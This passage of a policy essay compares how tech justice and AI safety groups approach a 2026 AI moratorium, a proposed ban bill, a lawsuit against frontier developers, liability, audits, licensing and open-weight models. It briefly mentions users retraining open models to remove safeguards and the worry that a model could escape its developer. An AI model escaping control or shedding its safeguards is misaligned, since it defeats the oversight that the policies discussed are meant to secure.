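1. Independent assessors certify advanced models against international safety and human rights standards before release, and the models have working containment and shutdown mechanisms.
2. Companies disclose serious incidents, failed tests, and how much they spend on development and on safety.
3. Companies have a legal duty to prevent harm to people and the environment throughout their supply chains, and both they and their executives face civil and criminal liability.
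4. Governments prohibit abilities that nobody can reliably control, including self-improvement that could outrun containment.
5. Governments strictly control the use of AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

The first and fourth conditions could have come from a safety organisation, while the third is a standard demand of human rights groups. The signatories wrote that they had themselves documented harms such as fraud, surveillance and the loss of entry-level jobs, but they cited "experts" for the threat to humanity's existence. This let them ask for a complete halt without vouching for the argument that AI might kill everyone.

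Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian organisation that defends free expression, had reached this position gradually. A year earlier it had joined a call for international limits on AI, described in its *MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check 'Unprecedented Dangers'*. The limits suggested then were narrower. *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* (Jackson, 2025) gives the examples of bans on using AI to launch nuclear weapons or carry out mass surveillance. A declaration by The Elders, a group of former national leaders and other public figures, similarly puts discrimination and data centres' water use alongside catastrophic biological, chemical and nuclear risks.

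Safety campaigners have also borrowed from tech justice. The Center for AI Safety is collecting signatures for a global slowdown through Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a campaign led by popular video makers. The campaign page includes a warning that AI could be the last thing that happens to humanity, along with questions about how many scams people will suffer and how many artists will have to compete with copies of themselves. This fits Trippenbach and colleagues' findings about which messages raise concern. However, signatories agree only to a two-sentence statement about control and a slowdown, which contains no demands on behalf of artists.

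### Elections, a bill and a lawsuit

Progressive groups also took the issue to that autumn's congressional elections. In October, Guardrails Action warned politicians that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety regulations, according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026). Brian Chen had advised avoiding the word "safety" in 2023, but this threat showed that left-wing campaigners no longer did so automatically.

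Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed the most ambitious bill the month before. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until federal safeguards are in place. Casar said that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) contrasts the bill with Amodei's proposal for legislation, which safety experts criticised because it would still allow dangerous progress.

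Sanders had already called for a national halt to data centre construction in December 2025, when more than 230 environmental and community groups asked Congress for one. For decades he has focused mainly on low pay and the power of the rich, so he came to the safety community's demand by a different route. His support is good evidence that one politician can hold both sets of concerns, but weaker evidence that the two communities have merged. No bill imposing a halt has passed.

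On 12 November four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or releasing new frontier models. The four are Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, 2026). All but the Irreplaceable Education Fund had signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

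The plaintiffs are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court stop business practices that break other laws. They call five practices unlawful, including building AI that improves itself and developing superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports their argument that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems.

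Private plaintiffs can use this law only if they have lost money or property themselves. The four organisations say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar claim from a doctors' association in 2023, so this part of the case is plausible. Persuading a judge that it is unlawful to develop a technology at all will be much harder. When Bot Mutiny described the complaint, no court had ruled on it and the companies had not responded.

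The plaintiffs rely partly on the executives' statements. Swenson mentions Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that things go "really, really badly" and Musk's remark in 2023 about "civilization destruction". The plaintiffs are using such statements as admissions, whereas many tech justice advocates regard them as advertising. The plaintiffs' use of the statements doesn't show why the executives made them, but it does mean that talk of catastrophe can expose a company to legal risk as well as attract investors.

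The shared remedy sought in the suit also has limits. The Unfair Competition Law allows court orders and the return of money, but not damages for injuries. Even if the plaintiffs won everything they asked for and the companies had to stop building new models, a family like Adam Raine's would still have to sue separately for compensation, and police could keep using their existing face recognition software.

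### The demands compared

Neither community has an agreed programme, so the table describes tendencies. It draws on the declaration, the moratorium statement, the bills and the campaigns already described.

| Issue | Tech justice groups tend to want | AI safety groups tend to want | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Companies and executives to answer for harm of every size | Companies and executives to answer above all for disasters | Agreement on the principle |
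| Outside audits | Tests for discrimination and other rights violations | Tests for dangerous abilities and loss of control | Agreement on access, different tests |
| A pause | A halt until the law protects people's rights | A halt or slowdown until developers can control their systems | Agreement on stopping, possible conflict over restarting |
| Bans on particular uses | No mass surveillance or police face recognition | No AI control of nuclear weapons | Some agreement, much indifference |
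| Data centres | Less pollution and lower use of water and electricity | Knowledge of who has the most computing power | Mostly indifference |
| Licensing of large developers | Strong oversight that doesn't protect the biggest firms | Official permission to build or release the riskiest models | Partial conflict |
| Open-weight models | Often, protection for them | Often, limits on the most capable ones | Conflict |

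*Liability* is the easiest subject to agree on. The declaration and the moratorium statement both call for criminal penalties for executives in some cases. Campaigns disagree about details such as who can bring a case. Under California's 2025 law on frontier models, only the attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million for each violation. That may make a developer more careful, but a person rejected by a hiring program gets nothing from it. Tech justice groups usually want victims to be able to sue. The Project Liberty Institute, which is connected to the Pro-Human AI Coalition, signed the declaration but noted that its provisions on liability and on competition between AI companies still needed work.

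Both communities want outsiders to audit the companies. An auditor needs similar legal powers to test whether a model is racially biased and whether it can design a pathogen, so the two communities can campaign together for those powers. They may then compete for the auditor's time. AI Now argued in 2023 that audits can strengthen the technology industry, because companies may use them to avoid stricter rules.

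The most surprising agreement is on a pause. Human rights and civil society groups issued the moratorium statement, yet they demand more than many safety organisations do, since they want to stop the sale and financing of frontier models as well as their development. Amodei wants companies to slow down but opposes a general pause.

The groups would come into conflict when someone proposed to end the moratorium. Suppose that in 2030 researchers find a reliable way to keep advanced models under control, and most scientists and voters accept it. The declaration's ban on superintelligence would then have served its purpose, but the moratorium would continue until companies also accepted liability for harm throughout their supply chains, including harm to the people who label their data. Some safety groups would see no reason to wait for that, while the human rights groups would lose their main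 source of leverage if they agreed to end the moratorium sooner.

Safety organisations are mostly indifferent to *bans on particular uses*. Both communities have supported limits on AI in warfare, and the 2025 call for international limits includes mass surveillance, but safety organisations have done little for campaigns against police face recognition. Nothing in the case for AI safety requires them to oppose such a ban, so tech justice groups could ask for their signatures and offer to sign safety statements in return.

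*Data centres* are a similar case. People in Boxtown want cleaner air, while many safety researchers are concerned about the computing power that data centres supply for training frontier models. Both might support a halt to construction in the United States. But if the company built the same data centre in another country, Boxtown would benefit and the danger from a more powerful model would be unchanged. Safety researchers who want inspectors to verify an international slowdown may prefer a few very large sites to many small ones, because inspectors could find them more easily, but this would expose the people living next to those sites to more pollution.

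*Licensing* could be harder for small firms to afford than for large ones. If testing and paperwork cost $5 million for each model, they add 50 per cent to the cost of a model that takes $10 million to train, but only 0.5 per cent to the cost of one that takes $1 billion. The extra cost might make a small firm give up, which is why Greer warns against "entrenching the largest players".

Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting small developers. SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million, and the strictest parts of California's 2025 law apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047 in 2024, which counts against the simplest form of the regulatory capture argument. They may still prefer a weaker licensing system that they helped to design.

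### Open models and concentrated power

Open-weight models cause the most serious conflict, because a measure that reduces one danger can increase the other. A model's weights are the numbers set during training. If a company publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run, study and change the model. Otherwise, people outside the company can use it only through the company's service, on its terms.

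Many digital rights campaigners value open weights because they give people an alternative to a few large firms. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to a technology company, and a university can adapt one to a language that the big firms neglect. Outsiders can also test an open model without asking permission, whereas METR could publish only the evidence that Anthropic allowed.

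Safety researchers worry that a developer can withdraw a faulty closed model but can't delete the copies of an open-weight one that people have downloaded. Users can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards. And if thousands of people had been running Anthropic's models on their own machines, the company would have had no central records to search for the break-ins.

The first version of SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, which is impossible once other people have copies. Critics such as Fei-Fei Li argued that the bill would discourage companies from publishing their models and so hurt the universities and small firms that depend on them. Wiener amended the bill to require developers to shut down only the copies they controlled, and to make anyone who spent more than $10 million on retraining a model responsible for the result. Many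 defenders of open models still opposed it, because the original developer could be liable for a disaster that someone else caused with a copy retrained for less than that.

The moratorium statement would raise the same problem, because its signatories want every advanced model to have effective containment and shutdown mechanisms before release, and a model that anyone can copy would probably fail that test. But Greer wants rules that do not undermine open-source models. These two tech justice positions appeared within about two weeks of each other and are hard to combine, so the conflict also exists within the tech justice community. The declaration avoids this conflict. Its signatories want powerful systems to have an off-switch for "human operators", which could mean whoever is running a copy, and they don't mention open weights.

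Tech justice researchers also disagree about how much power open models take away from large companies. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and AI Now co-director Sarah Myers West argued that publishing a model changes little while a few firms control the computing power, the data and the means of reaching customers. Their argument makes an exemption for open models look less useful against monopoly.

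Large models are expensive to run. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so the user needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $30,000 per chip, that costs $390,000 before electricity and staff. A university might afford that, but a tenants' association would have to rent the chips, quite possibly from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Smaller models are much cheaper to run, and they also worry safety researchers least.

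Governments could compromise by leaving small and medium-sized models alone and requiring outside tests only before a company publishes the weights of a very capable one. They could also pay for computers that universities and nonprofits can use. SB 1047 included a plan for such a public computing service, and California kept it in the 2025 law. Economic Security Project could support that plan because it weakens monopolies, and the safety groups could support it because academics could use the computers for safety research.

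The compromise fails for a model that doesn't pass the test. If a regulator decides that a model is too dangerous to publish, the rule would prevent strangers from misusing the weights, but the company that built it would still have a powerful tool that nobody outside can examine, and may be able to use it or sell access to it. A safety researcher who mainly fears terrorists may accept this, but a tech justice advocate who mainly fears the company will not, and neither will a safety researcher who expects the model to escape from its developer.

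A complete moratorium avoids the choice because it denies the most dangerous models to everyone, including the large companies. This may help explain why human rights groups have found it easier to support a halt than a licensing system. A slowdown of the kind Amodei proposed does not avoid the choice, because the leading companies would keep their models and still build new ones, but more slowly.
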